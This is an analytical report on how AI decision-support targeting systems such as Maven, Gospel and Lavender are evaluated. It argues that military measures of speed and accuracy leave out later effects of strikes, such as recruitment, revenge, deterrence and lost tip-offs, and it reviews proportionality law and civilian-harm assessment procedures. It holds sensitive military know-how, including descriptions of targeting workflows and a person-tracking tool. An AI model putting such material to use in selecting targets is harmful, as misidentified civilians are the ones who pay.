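# Measuring the later effects of AI targeting: recruitment, retaliation and other consequences of strikes

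## What AI targeting systems do and what their evaluation leaves out

An AI targeting system is software that finds, ranks, nominates or selects targets for an armed force, with or without human approval of each one. The United States used such software in its 2026 air campaign against Iran, and journalists have reported that Israel used several such systems in Gaza. Militaries judge these systems mostly by their speed, how accurately they label things and what the bombs destroy.

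A strike also changes what people do afterwards. A dead man's brother may join an armed group. A shopkeeper who used to phone in tips may stop, a commander may move fighters to the next valley, and an attack the dead man was planning may never happen. These changes are the later effects of a strike, which military writers also call second-order or downstream effects. Some help the side that carried out the strike and some hurt it, and a fair evaluation would have to count both.

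Researchers have tried to measure the later effects of strikes in several wars, but almost all of their causal evidence comes from strikes that modern AI did not select. Some of that evidence should still apply to AI targeting, because a family that loses a child usually cannot tell whether an analyst or a program chose the house as a target, and has little reason to care. But software can change how many strikes there are, what kinds of places they hit and which mistakes they involve, and studies of slower campaigns are a weaker guide to the effects of those changes.

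### The targeting cycle

Published military doctrines divide up the work of targeting in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the attack, and assessing it. There is a finer account of US practice, taken from the journalist Shashank Joshi, in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Put together, the work on one target runs roughly like this:

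1. Finding. Drones, satellites and intercepted signals supply the raw material, far more of it than people can look at. In Iraq and Afghanistan some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank. Software now does a first pass.
2. Identifying. Someone has to decide whether the object is a missile launcher or a water truck. Computer-vision models, which label objects in images, propose an answer for an analyst to confirm or reject. For people, software can compare a person's habits with those of known suspects.
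3. Nominating. Intelligence staff put the target on a list with thousands of others, and keep a separate "no-strike" list of places such as schools. Software can generate candidates and rank them.
4. Estimating collateral damage. A specialist called a weaponeer matches the target with a munition, and the staff estimate how many civilians it would kill or injure. Software can recommend the munition. Some commentators think it could improve the civilian estimate too, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure.
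5. Approving. A lawyer advises and a commander decides. US policy still requires a human to select every target.
6. Striking. Planners turn approved targets into orders for aircraft and missile units. Software can keep track of the target in the meantime. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of an Israeli system, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", that uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person is at a given place.
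7. Assessing damage. Analysts study images and other intelligence to judge whether the strike destroyed its target or whether they should order another. Software can help detect the damage.

In practice the steps overlap, and some targets go through them very quickly. According to LatestLY, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets in Iran had emerged in real time.

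AI is used least in the first of the four phases, setting a campaign's goals. Blanchard and Bruun think its use there is still more an aspiration than a reality. Militaries mostly use the software after they have decided what the bombing is meant to achieve.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is an AI targeting system whose output goes to a person who decides whether to strike. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The same equipment can be both. The US Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires without the operator.

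An autonomous weapon that classifies a civilian as a fighter attacks unless something stops it, but the same error by a decision-support system leads to a strike only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Testing decision-support software alone therefore cannot predict how many wrong strikes it will lead to, because that also depends on how often its users catch its mistakes. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

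By their users' own account, the systems reported in Iran and Gaza are decision-support systems.

### Maven and the war on Iran

Maven Smart System is a map-based program built mainly by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first largely to analyse drone video. According to CSIS, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box. The user picks one, compares the available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Palantir later added language models. When the Iran war began, the model in use was Anthropic's Claude, which mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, a source told CBS News.

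In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools were cutting work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that he did not name any system.

How much of the campaign Maven accounts for is a harder question. The figure that commentators attach to it, about 13,500 strikes, has a good official source: Cooper (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told a Senate committee on 14 May that US forces had carried out "over 13,500 strikes" in 38 days. But Cooper mentioned neither Maven nor AI. The White House had earlier counted more than 13,000 targets, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. (Targets and strikes are different units, since one target can take several strikes.)

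Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the operation "leveraged" Maven for strike missions and gave the number of targets as 13,000, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*. "Leveraged" could mean that the software proposed the targets, or that officers had its map open while they worked. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran of what the activity had produced.

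*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, makes a stronger claim, that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 strikes. For support, it links to a Reuters story published in March, three weeks into the war, when the count stood at "thousands", so that story cannot be the source of a total for the whole campaign. The claim may well be true, but it needs better support. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, was more careful about the first day's 1,000 targets, telling Democracy Now! that they were "not exclusively down to AI".

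A smaller figure comes from a lawsuit over gas turbines at a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. The US government intervened in the suit in June and filed a sworn statement by Stanley about the military's use of xAI's Grok model. The figure appears in the headline of eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, where "helped direct" leaves the same doubt as "leveraged".

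Outsiders know even less about earlier wars. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Maven's algorithms from December 2017 onwards remains classified. The program has since grown, and more than 100,000 people used it by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Once most of a headquarters works in one program, "Maven supported this strike" is true of nearly every strike and gives an evaluator very little information.

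### Gospel and Lavender

Public knowledge of Israel's systems comes much more from journalism. According to that reporting, Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks individuals as suspected members of armed groups. The best-known account of Lavender is an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by Yuval Abraham, who relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

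Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) classes both as tools that draw inferences from data, for instance to classify people or objects. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, the lawyers Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine the reported Israeli uses and argue that the software has become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, rather than only informing those decisions, and that this can displace human judgement before anyone formally approves a strike.

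The Israeli military has acknowledged using software to produce targets faster. It denies using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and describes its systems as aids for analysts. The two sides disagree about what Lavender does, while the open question about Maven is how much the software contributed.

### What militaries measure

Classification accuracy, the share of cases the software labels correctly, varies greatly with conditions. Snow, foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and its accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain, according to Airwars. Abraham's sources said a manual check of several hundred names found Lavender right about 90% of the time.

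A single accuracy figure can be misleading when real targets are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 fighters live among 990,000 civilians, and a program flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians. The program labels nearly 99% of the population correctly, but it flags 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians, so more than half the people it flags are civilians. An evaluator therefore needs to know what share of the flagged people are fighters. That share depends on the decision threshold, the score above which the program flags someone. Lowering the threshold flags more people and usually reduces the share who are fighters.

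Accuracy also depends on what the software is supposed to recognise. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The detection was accurate, because there was a vehicle. The attack killed two of the three men inside. The survivor, whose case Shabibi recounts, said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

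Officials most often quote speed, measured as the time from detection to strike or as the staff needed to keep up a given pace. CSIS reports that in US 18th Airborne Corps exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. This comparison concerns productivity. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but the evidence it gives for this is again about speed and staffing.

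Other published figures measure volume. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor (2026). The Pentagon also publishes figures for computer use. Breaking Defense reports that Maven's peak daily consumption of tokens, the small units of text that language models process, rose by 4,425% during the war.

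Predicted collateral damage is the one routine measure that concerns civilians, and it is a forecast made before the strike. It can be no more accurate than the information about who is in the building. An outdated record can list a school as part of a military base, as apparently happened at Minab on the first day of the war. Even a perfect forecast would cover only the people the weapon hits.

Battle damage assessment comes last. Cooper's statement to the Senate reports many of its results, including that US forces damaged or destroyed over 85% of Iran's missile, drone and naval industry, knocked out 82% of its air-defence missile systems and sank or wrecked 161 vessels. These figures show whether the weapons hit the targets planners chose. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) similarly points out that a strike can count as "precise" if it hits its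 intended target, however much harm it causes nearby.

### Performance and effect

US military doctrine distinguishes measures of performance, which record whether a unit carried out its task, from measures of effectiveness, which record whether the task brought the goal closer. Nearly all the measures just described are measures of performance. Joshi, quoted in Defense One, saw "operational excellence" in the use of tools like Maven but no "causal mechanism" linking the targets to the aims of the war.

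In the Iran campaign, official figures and independent data gave different pictures of Iran's attacks. Ten days in, Caine said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. WTOP compared the official damage totals with data from the conflict-monitoring group ACLED, which showed Iranian strikes continuing at a fairly steady pace from 28 February into April. Caine and ACLED may both be right if he was counting drones and missiles and ACLED was counting attacks. Cooper did list "second-order effects" in his May statement, including desertions, confusion in Iran's leadership and a broken supply line to its allies, but all of them favoured the United States. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by late November Iran was still striking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former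 US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

Iran might have attacked more without the bombing, so none of this proves that the bombing failed or that it caused the later attacks. It also doesn't show that the targets selected with Maven were poor, since a campaign with slower tools might have had the same result.

Existing checks miss the later effects of strikes. Human Rights Watch stresses that tests in simulations, exercises and operational trials give only a partial picture of how a system performs and fails, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to another. The gap is wider for later effects, because testing on labelled images or an exercise range leaves no bereaved relatives who might take up arms. Damage assessment covers real strikes, but only the state of the target soon afterwards. Recruitment may take months and appear in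 another district. By then analysts have moved on to other targets, and any rise in violence has many possible explanations.

The ranking rules and decision thresholds in targeting software help determine which strikes happen and how many. If those choices change what happens afterward, somebody has to measure the effects, whoever turns out to be responsible for them. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely performed as programmed, which is a version of the argument that a targeting program should be judged only on its own task and strategy left to commanders. That is a reasonable way to divide blame, but it is not enough for evaluating the software.

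Measuring a strike's later effects means comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the strike or under a different way of choosing targets. In an invented example, a program flags a workshop where an armed group builds roadside bombs, and an analyst agrees. An aircraft destroys the workshop, killing two bomb-makers and a neighbour. The group made ten attacks in the district in the three months before the strike and six in the three months after. Suppose the group was already running out of money and would have made only nine attacks without the strike. The later effect is then three fewer attacks, rather than the four suggested by comparing before and after. Even that total can combine opposing effects. The loss of the bomb-makers might have prevented five attacks, while the neighbour's cousins joined the group and added two.

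Judging the program requires comparing the strike with what analysts would have done without it. Suppose they would have found the same workshop a week later and hit it at night, with the neighbour away, and that only five attacks would have followed. The noon strike prevented three attacks compared with no strike at all, but relying on the program led to one more attack than the analysts' strike would have. An evaluator cannot observe the nine attacks expected without a strike or the five expected after the analysts' strike, and has to estimate both numbers from other places, dates or targets that resemble this one closely enough.

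## Choosing which later effects to count, and for how long

The hypothetical strike on the bomb workshop changed later violence in two ways, by removing two bomb-makers and by leading the neighbour's cousins to join the group. A real strike can affect it in many more ways. An evaluator should list these possible effects before looking at any data, because someone who sees a district's attack figures first can nearly always find an explanation that fits them.

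Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, start from a simple model of how an insurgent group produces attacks. The group needs people, as well as organisation (money, weapons and competent leaders). Its opponents prevent more attacks when they have more troops and when civilians tell them more. A strike can therefore change the number of attacks through the group's manpower, its organisation, or what civilians pass on. The model also gives a reason to expect different effects in different wars. Losing a tip-off matters a lot where foreign troops are numerous, as in Iraq, because they could have acted on it. An extra recruit matters more where troops are few, as in Afghanistan.

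### Effects that add to later violence

Revenge is the most familiar effect. When a strike kills someone's son, his family or neighbours may take up arms against whoever they hold responsible. Condra and colleagues expect this most where custom demands vengeance, as the Pashtun social code does in parts of Afghanistan. People can also turn to violence over grievances that don't involve a death. *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid and colleagues, 2016) describes an Afghan elder, famous for fighting the Soviets, who at first strongly supported the American presence. Local rivals were feeding US forces false intelligence to settle old scores, and when the Americans hunted the elder, he began a deadly insurrection. A targeting program that draws on the same informers' reports could nominate the same man more quickly.

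Recruitment can also happen at a distance. An armed group circulates pictures of the dead, and somebody three provinces away who knew none of them decides to join. Condra and colleagues call this the propaganda effect.

After losing men, a group's leaders may order a quick attack to prove to followers, rivals and the enemy that they can still fight. Such retaliation requires neither new recruits nor civilian deaths, so in principle an evaluator can distinguish it from revenge by mourners.

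Strikes may also reduce tip-offs from civilians. People nearby usually notice when a group plants a bomb or prepares an ambush. If a strike has made them angry with the soldiers or afraid of them, they may keep quiet, and a bomb that soldiers would have found goes off. AI targeting systems rely heavily on drones and intercepted signals, so losing an informant may affect them less than it affected a patrol in Iraq. But informants are also one way to learn that a building on the target list is now a school.

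Displacement means that fighters move and carry out their attacks elsewhere, so a strike in one valley may increase violence in the next. Condra and colleagues also mention the reverse, in which a group sends men and weapons into the struck area to replace what it lost there.

Lost legitimacy is slower to appear and harder to attribute to any one strike. Kolenda and colleagues conclude that civilian harm by US, allied and Afghan forces helped the Taliban grow, weakened the Afghan government's standing and strained its relations with Washington. They rely partly on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts, and Kolenda had helped design the coalition's policy of restraint, so their conclusion is an informed judgement rather than a causal estimate. A further complication is that villagers sometimes blamed the coalition for Taliban bombs too, reasoning that without foreign troops there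 would have been no bomb. *U.S. Needs to Redefine Afghan Fight, Top Commander Says* (Baker, 2009) attributes this observation to General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition in Afghanistan.

Escalation between states can spread a strike's effects beyond the district it hit. In December 2019, an Iranian-backed militia's rocket attack killed an American in Iraq. During the escalation that followed, the US killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. In March, rockets killed two American soldiers and a British one at Taji base, and Stratfor (2020) relayed unconfirmed reports of US airstrikes in response. Each round was a response to an earlier one and a possible cause of the next, so an evaluator has to decide in advance how many rounds to attribute to a strike.

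### Effects that reduce it

A strike that kills a bomb-maker or burns a weapons store leaves the group less able to attack. Most strikes aim for this effect, called lost capacity. It can be large, but groups replace what they lose. Frankel (2010) argued in *Why Killing Enemy Leaders Rarely Works*, based on seven years of war in Iraq, that removing leaders had little or no effect on a group's ability to attack. Removing a leader can even backfire. Callahan (2020) reported in *Here's why the drone strike that killed Iranian general Qassem Soleimani* that the political scientist Max Abrahms predicted Soleimani's organisation might become more violent without him. A specialist who is hard to replace may be a better target than a leader whose deputies can take over.

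Deterrence works on people the strike did not hit. Fighters may decide the work has become too dangerous, and commanders may call off attacks for fear of being next. Wilner (2010), in *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan*, set out to measure this influence. Deterrence depends on people believing they will be safer if they stop. If a program often marks civilians as fighters, staying at home begins to look no safer than joining, and deterrence weakens even as strikes increase.

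States can use strikes to press a government as well as to frighten individuals. For example, the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *CENTCOM Requests Ideas for Punishing Iran* reports that weeks of strikes on Iran in the 2026 campaign had failed to shift its negotiating position, though they may have deterred some attacks.

Disrupted planning is a more modest effect. People who fear a strike change phones, sleep in different houses and stop meeting, and they plan fewer attacks while they do so. As a result, some attacks never happen and others happen a month late.

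### Telling the effects apart

These effects differ in when and where they appear. The table's times and places for revenge, propaganda, tip-offs and lost capacity follow Condra and colleagues, who treat two weeks or less as the short run and two to three months as the long run. The other entries are inferred from how each effect works, and data could prove them wrong.

| Effect | Where attacks should change | When | What would set it apart |
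|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | More, close to the strike | Builds over two to three months | Stronger after the deaths of women and children |
| Propaganda | More, wherever the news travels | Builds over two to three months | Depends on publicity more than distance |
| Show of resolve | More, wherever the group can still reach a visible target | Days to weeks, then fades | Follows damaging strikes that killed no civilians |
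| Fewer tip-offs | More, close to the strike | Within about two weeks | Soldiers find fewer bombs before they explode |
| Displacement | Fewer near the strike, more in neighbouring districts | As soon as fighters can move | The total for the wider area barely changes |
| Lost legitimacy | More, across the country | Months to years | Allies and officials withdraw cooperation first |
| Escalation between states | More, possibly in another country | Days to months, in rounds | Governments or their proxies carry out the attacks |
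| Lost capacity | Fewer, where the dead fighters operated | At once, fading within two to three months | Attacks that need scarce skills fall most |
| Deterrence | Fewer, wherever people expect to be next | For as long as they expect more strikes | Attacks fall even where nobody died |
| Disrupted planning | Fewer, across the planners' network | Days to weeks, then a rebound | Postponed attacks arrive late |

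Some pairs of effects remain difficult to separate. After a strike that kills civilians, fewer tip-offs should increase attacks during the first fortnight, while the group's lost capacity should reduce them in the same place. An evaluator who found no change might conclude that the strike had no effect, when two sizeable effects had cancelled out. The strikes that kill civilians may also be the ones that damage the group most, because commanders accept more risk to civilians when the target is valuable. Attacks could then fall after civilian deaths even though the deaths themselves made people angrier.

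Condra and colleagues tried to separate the effects by looking at who had died. They expected lost capacity to show more clearly after the deaths of men, and revenge after the deaths of women and children. In Afghanistan, the overall pattern looked most like revenge.

AI targeting could change the balance between these effects. If software mostly adds low-ranking men to the target list, each strike will destroy less capacity, but the families of those killed will be as angry as before.

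An evaluator should also avoid counting the same harm more than once. If the cousin of someone killed in a strike becomes aggrieved, enlists and plants a bomb, those are three stages of one effect. The natural total to report is attacks and the deaths they cause. The evaluator should measure recruitment and tip-offs separately to explain that total. Lost legitimacy and interstate escalation need their own entries, since a government can harm its ally without attacking anyone, for example by closing an airbase to it.

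### Insurgent math

The simplest account of recruitment is a sum:

F1 = F0 − K + R

Here F0 is the number of fighters before a strike, K the number killed, R the number recruited and F1 the number afterwards. The group shrinks only if R is smaller than K, meaning that each death brings in fewer than one recruit on average. US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the same comparison in a memo that asked whether the United States was removing terrorists faster than others could recruit them. As Small Wars Journal points out, he did not consider that American force might help the recruiters.

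In guidance to his troops in August 2009, quoted at length in Boot's *How We Can Win in Afghanistan*, McChrystal imagined a group of ten insurgents of whom two are killed. He reasoned that the dead men probably had many relatives who would want vengeance, so "10 minus 2 equals 20 (or more) rather than 8". Putting 20 into the formula gives 20 = 10 − 2 + R, so R is 12, or six recruits for every man killed. He added that the number would be much higher if civilians had died too.

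Five weeks or so later, in a speech in London on 1 October, McChrystal gave a fuller version, which *McChrystal Pushes COIN, COIN, COIN* (2009) reproduces. This time the ten minus two could leave eight, or only two, because six of the survivors might decide that insurgency had become too dangerous. He thought 20 more likely. To get the answer of two, the formula needs another term, Q, for fighters who quit:

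F1 = F0 − K − Q + R = 10 − 2 − 6 + 0 = 2

The general best known for warning that strikes create insurgents also allowed for deterrence, but the version of his sum that people usually repeat leaves it out. According to The American Conservative, he said at a briefing in Berlin that two or more fighters would replace each one killed, so killing two of ten would leave at least 12. He used these sums to teach soldiers and officials to think about recruitment, and none of them is an estimate from data.

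Even with Q, the formula compares the group's size before and after the strike and leaves out the counterfactual, the size it would have reached without the strike. Suppose five of the 12 recruits would have joined that season anyway. The group would then have grown from ten to 15 without the strike, instead of to 20. The strike added five fighters, although the headcount rose by ten. The same correction applies to the dead and the quitters, since some of them might have left anyway.

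The formula also counts all fighters equally. A group that loses its only electronics expert and gains six teenagers has grown by five but may carry out fewer attacks for some time. The formula doesn't account for timing either. The two deaths are immediate, while the recruits may arrive over months and need training before they are useful.

There is a more specific gap for AI targeting. K counts only fighters, so when a program mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the strike removes nobody from the group and can still add recruits. Suppose, with invented rates, that every ten dead fighters bring in five people who would not otherwise have joined, and every ten dead civilians bring in eight. If 90 of 100 people killed were fighters, the group loses 90 members and gains 53, a net loss of 37. The earlier invented program flagged slightly more civilians than fighters, so about 48 of every 100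 people killed on its advice would be fighters. The group would lose those 48 and gain about 66, growing by about 18. With these rates, the strikes start to enlarge the group once fewer than about 62% of the dead are fighters. Nobody knows the true rates for any campaign that used AI, and they surely differ between places. But a program's decision threshold, which looks like a technical setting, could determine whether a campaign shrinks or enlarges the group it targets.

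### How long to count

A short horizon favours effects that come quickly. An evaluation that stops after two weeks will include most of the disruption and lost capacity, any quick retaliation and the first drop in tip-offs, but it will miss most recruits because the group will not have trained them yet.

In another invented case, a strike prevents four attacks in the first month and two in the second, after which the group has recovered. Revenge adds one attack in the second month and two in each of the next four. The running total looks like this:

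| Months counted | Net change in attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 fewer |
| 2 | 5 fewer |
| 3 | 3 fewer |
| 4 | 1 fewer |
| 5 | 1 more |
| 6 | 3 more |

A commander reporting after two months and a critic writing after six could disagree about the same strike and both be right. A short count can also make a strike look worse than it was. Suppose the targeted group responds with an immediate burst of attacks to show resolve, but the loss of a skilled bomb-maker prevents other attacks for a year. A two-week count would include the burst and miss most of the attacks prevented.

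Over longer horizons, a strike's effects are harder to separate from those of elections, harvests, offensives and further strikes, all of which also affect violence. At the 300 to 500 targets a day that the Iran campaign settled into, a strike's effects in its third month would overlap with those of thousands of others. Studies of slower campaigns could sometimes follow one incident for weeks before the next occurred nearby. With AI-assisted campaigns, an evaluator may have to compare districts or periods with different rates of strikes instead of following single strikes.

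Grievances can outlast any practical evaluation. Condra and colleagues cite a former Taliban official who said in 2010 that a massacre of Taliban prisoners in 2001 still motivated the fighting. His remark is testimony, so it doesn't measure the effect, and it concerns a massacre rather than an airstrike. The Dupuy Institute, which studies past conflicts, puts the average insurgency at ten years and warns that winning one can take 20 or more. A child who loses a parent at the beginning may be old enough to fight before the end. But no method described so far could credibly attribute an attack in 2046 to a strike in 2026, so an evaluator should describe effects across a generation as a risk, without adding a number for them to the total.

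For the remaining effects, it is sensible to fix several time horizons before seeing the data, such as two weeks, three months and a year, and to publish the result for each. An analyst who chooses a single horizon afterwards can too easily stop counting at the point that gives the most convenient result.

### Reverberating effects and the law

Humanitarian organisations use the term "reverberating effects" for harms that reach civilians through damaged services and infrastructure. For example, a bomb cuts a power line, the water pumps stop and people fall ill. These harms are not later effects in the sense used here, because nobody has decided to join a group or plant a bomb. They can lead to later effects, however, if people without water or work come to hate whoever bombed them.

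UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, maps these harms in three steps, from damaged infrastructure through disrupted services to civilians' well-being. Its researchers have published two sets of indicators for tracking them. CISR's *Menu of indicators to measure the reverberating effects on civilians* (2021), a summary of the first, lists effects on health, education, culture, food and the economy. Malaret Baldo and Batault (2023), in *Second Menu of Indicators to Measure the Reverberating Effects on Civilians*, supply indicators for water and sanitation, food security, environmental damage and economic opportunities. An evaluator can use these largely unchanged for AI-assisted strikes, because damage to a water pump disrupts supply in the same way whether a person or an AI system proposed the target. But a rise in disease after a bombing may have other causes,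 and UNIDIR's *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2022) includes the warning "Indicators, not proof".

Lawyers disagree about how many of these harms a commander must weigh before attacking. The rule of proportionality, in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule concerns what a reasonable commander could expect at the time, so a strike's actual consequences do not by themselves show whether it was lawful.

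Few dispute that the judgement includes patients who die when an attack cuts the power to their hospital, but there is disagreement about less direct harms. Those who read the rule broadly argue that "injury" covers mental harm and lasting illness, and that commanders should also weigh displacement and lost livelihoods. They can cite MEDBOX's *Reducing the humanitarian impact of the use of explosive weapons*, which describes the harm from explosive weapons in towns as a foreseeable and often widespread pattern, even where their use may be lawful. The US military's law-of-war manual adopts a narrower reading, which includes deaths soon after the attack at a hospital that loses power but leaves out remote harms such as the jobs lost when a tank factory burns.

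Much of this depends on what a commander can foresee, and that changes with evidence. Once someone has measured how often strikes on substations stop water pumps, the next commander has less excuse for not expecting the pumps to stop. Software that maps which hospital depends on which power line would have the same effect.

Recruitment and retaliation usually fall outside the judgement for other reasons. A man who joins an armed group has not suffered an injury in the rule's sense, and the soldiers he later kills are not civilians. If he kills civilians, the law holds him responsible because their deaths follow from his own decision. The case is harder when a militia has shot villagers after each of the last five strikes nearby. One argument for weighing the next killings is that they are foreseeable and the victims are civilians. The argument against is that a group could then protect itself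 from attack by threatening a massacre. Whichever view a commander takes, benefits should be treated the same way. The hope that a strike will discourage unknown people from fighting next year is hardly "concrete and direct", so a commander who leaves out recruitment should also leave out deterrence of that kind.

That leaves the later effects mostly to policy, where a military may set stricter limits than the law requires. In 2010 General David Petraeus, McChrystal's successor in Afghanistan, told the coalition that "every Afghan civilian death diminishes our cause". His directive, which ISAF, the NATO-led coalition, published in part, required the commander approving a strike to determine first that no civilians were present, with exceptions for risk to troops. The legal rule of proportionality would have allowed some civilian deaths. The reason for going further, according to Kolenda and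 colleagues, is that the vast majority of the harm the coalition did to civilians was lawful but damaged the mission anyway.

They also think that accumulated damage becomes irreversible at some point, which differs from war to war, and they complained in 2016 that the United States had no established method for measuring it. If they are right, a limit applied to each strike separately will not be enough. A program could nominate 1,000 targets that each fall within the limit, and the thousandth strike could do far more political damage than the first.

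## Establishing the direct civilian harm of each strike

A military that wants to know whether civilian deaths lead to later attacks first has to know which of its strikes killed civilians, and often it doesn't. A drone crew can watch a building collapse without seeing who was in the basement, and the damage assessment that follows focuses on the target. To find out, the military needs a civilian-harm assessment, a formal finding on whether one of its operations harmed civilians and how badly.

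The procedure for establishing civilian harm is the same whether an analyst or a program proposed the target, so most of what people have learned about it applies directly to AI targeting. The number of strikes is a separate problem, because assessors have struggled to keep up with much slower campaigns than the one in Iran.

### From a report to a finding

In the US military, small teams called civilian harm assessment cells are responsible for this work. They are based at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. A case can go through an initial review, then an assessment, and sometimes a full investigation.

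An assessment begins with a report that civilians may have died, which can come from the aircrew, a journalist, a relative or a monitoring group such as Airwars. Federal law requires the Pentagon to give the public a way to submit these reports (DoD Inspector General, 2026). Staff then compare the report with the strike records. Suppose a charity writes that a bomb killed a family in a named village on the evening of 3 May. Three villages in the province share that name, and the records use coordinates and Greenwich time rather than village names and local time. An analyst eventually finds one strike that fits, 400 metres from the second village. If the analyst had found no match, the case would normally have ended.

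Next the cell gathers evidence, such as video from the aircraft, satellite images, intercepted calls and photographs residents posted online. According to Associated Press' *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026), Central Command used US intelligence, imagery and open-source reporting to assess three strikes in Yemen in April 2025. Interviews are optional in practice, because Pentagon policy tells investigators to speak to witnesses and survivors "to the extent reasonably practical". In InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation*, Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International objected to that wording because she considers such interviews critical to any fair assessment.

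The cell then applies the current standard of proof, which comes from DoD Instruction 3000.17, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023). An assessment must state whether, based on the information available at the time, civilian casualties or damage to civilian property "more likely than not" occurred. NTD's *Pentagon Publishes New Guidance to Limit Civilian War Casualties* highlighted that phrase when the policy appeared. The threshold is in effect a probability above 50%, far lower than criminal courts require.

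That threshold suits a commander who needs a yes or a no, but it discards information an evaluator would want. If ten reports each have a 40% chance of being true, about four of them probably describe real deaths, yet the cell would record none. Recording the 40% would be more useful. Even after deciding that a strike harmed civilians, an evaluator still has to estimate how many, usually as a wide range.

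A positive finding can lead to a public acknowledgement, an entry in the annual report to Congress, a payment to the family or a change in how the command operates. A negative finding is usually just filed. It may mean that the evidence showed nobody died or that there was hardly any evidence, so a database should always code those two outcomes separately.

### Where cases drop out

The matching step removed nearly every case from the Iran campaign. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper told a House committee that Central Command knew of a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties and that "only one of them correlated with a U.S. strike", the one on the school at Minab. By his count US forces had used 13,629 munitions, and he said they had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools (The Intercept, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI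 Assessments*, 2026). Airwars had meanwhile recorded hundreds of incidents. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reported that the investigation of the Minab strike was still open at the end of August.

Cooper's "one" is the number of allegations his staff could tie to an American strike, not an estimate of how many strikes hurt civilians. Some of the gap is legitimate, because Israel was bombing the same country. Bowman's sources told him that scores of incidents deserved at least an initial review, and that many of them were Israeli strikes, which Israel would have to examine itself. In other cases, people disagree about whose weapon was used. Some analysts thought a video of an attack on an Iranian sports complex showed a US missile called a PrSM, but Central Command replied that it had fired none in the area and that the missile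 in the video was much larger.

Reports can also fail to reach a cell. When Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties from the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, it learned that Southern Command had no way to receive such evidence. The Pentagon redirected the group to another office.

Allegations that pass the matching stage may still be rejected for lack of evidence from the ground. In 2021 the New York Times reporter Azmat Khan examined more than 1,300 of the military's assessments from the air war against Islamic State. Investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed survivors or outside witnesses in two. There are decent reasons for this, since a team sent into enemy territory could be killed. But aerial video cannot show who was under a roof, so a cell that relies on it will tend to find allegations uncorroborated.

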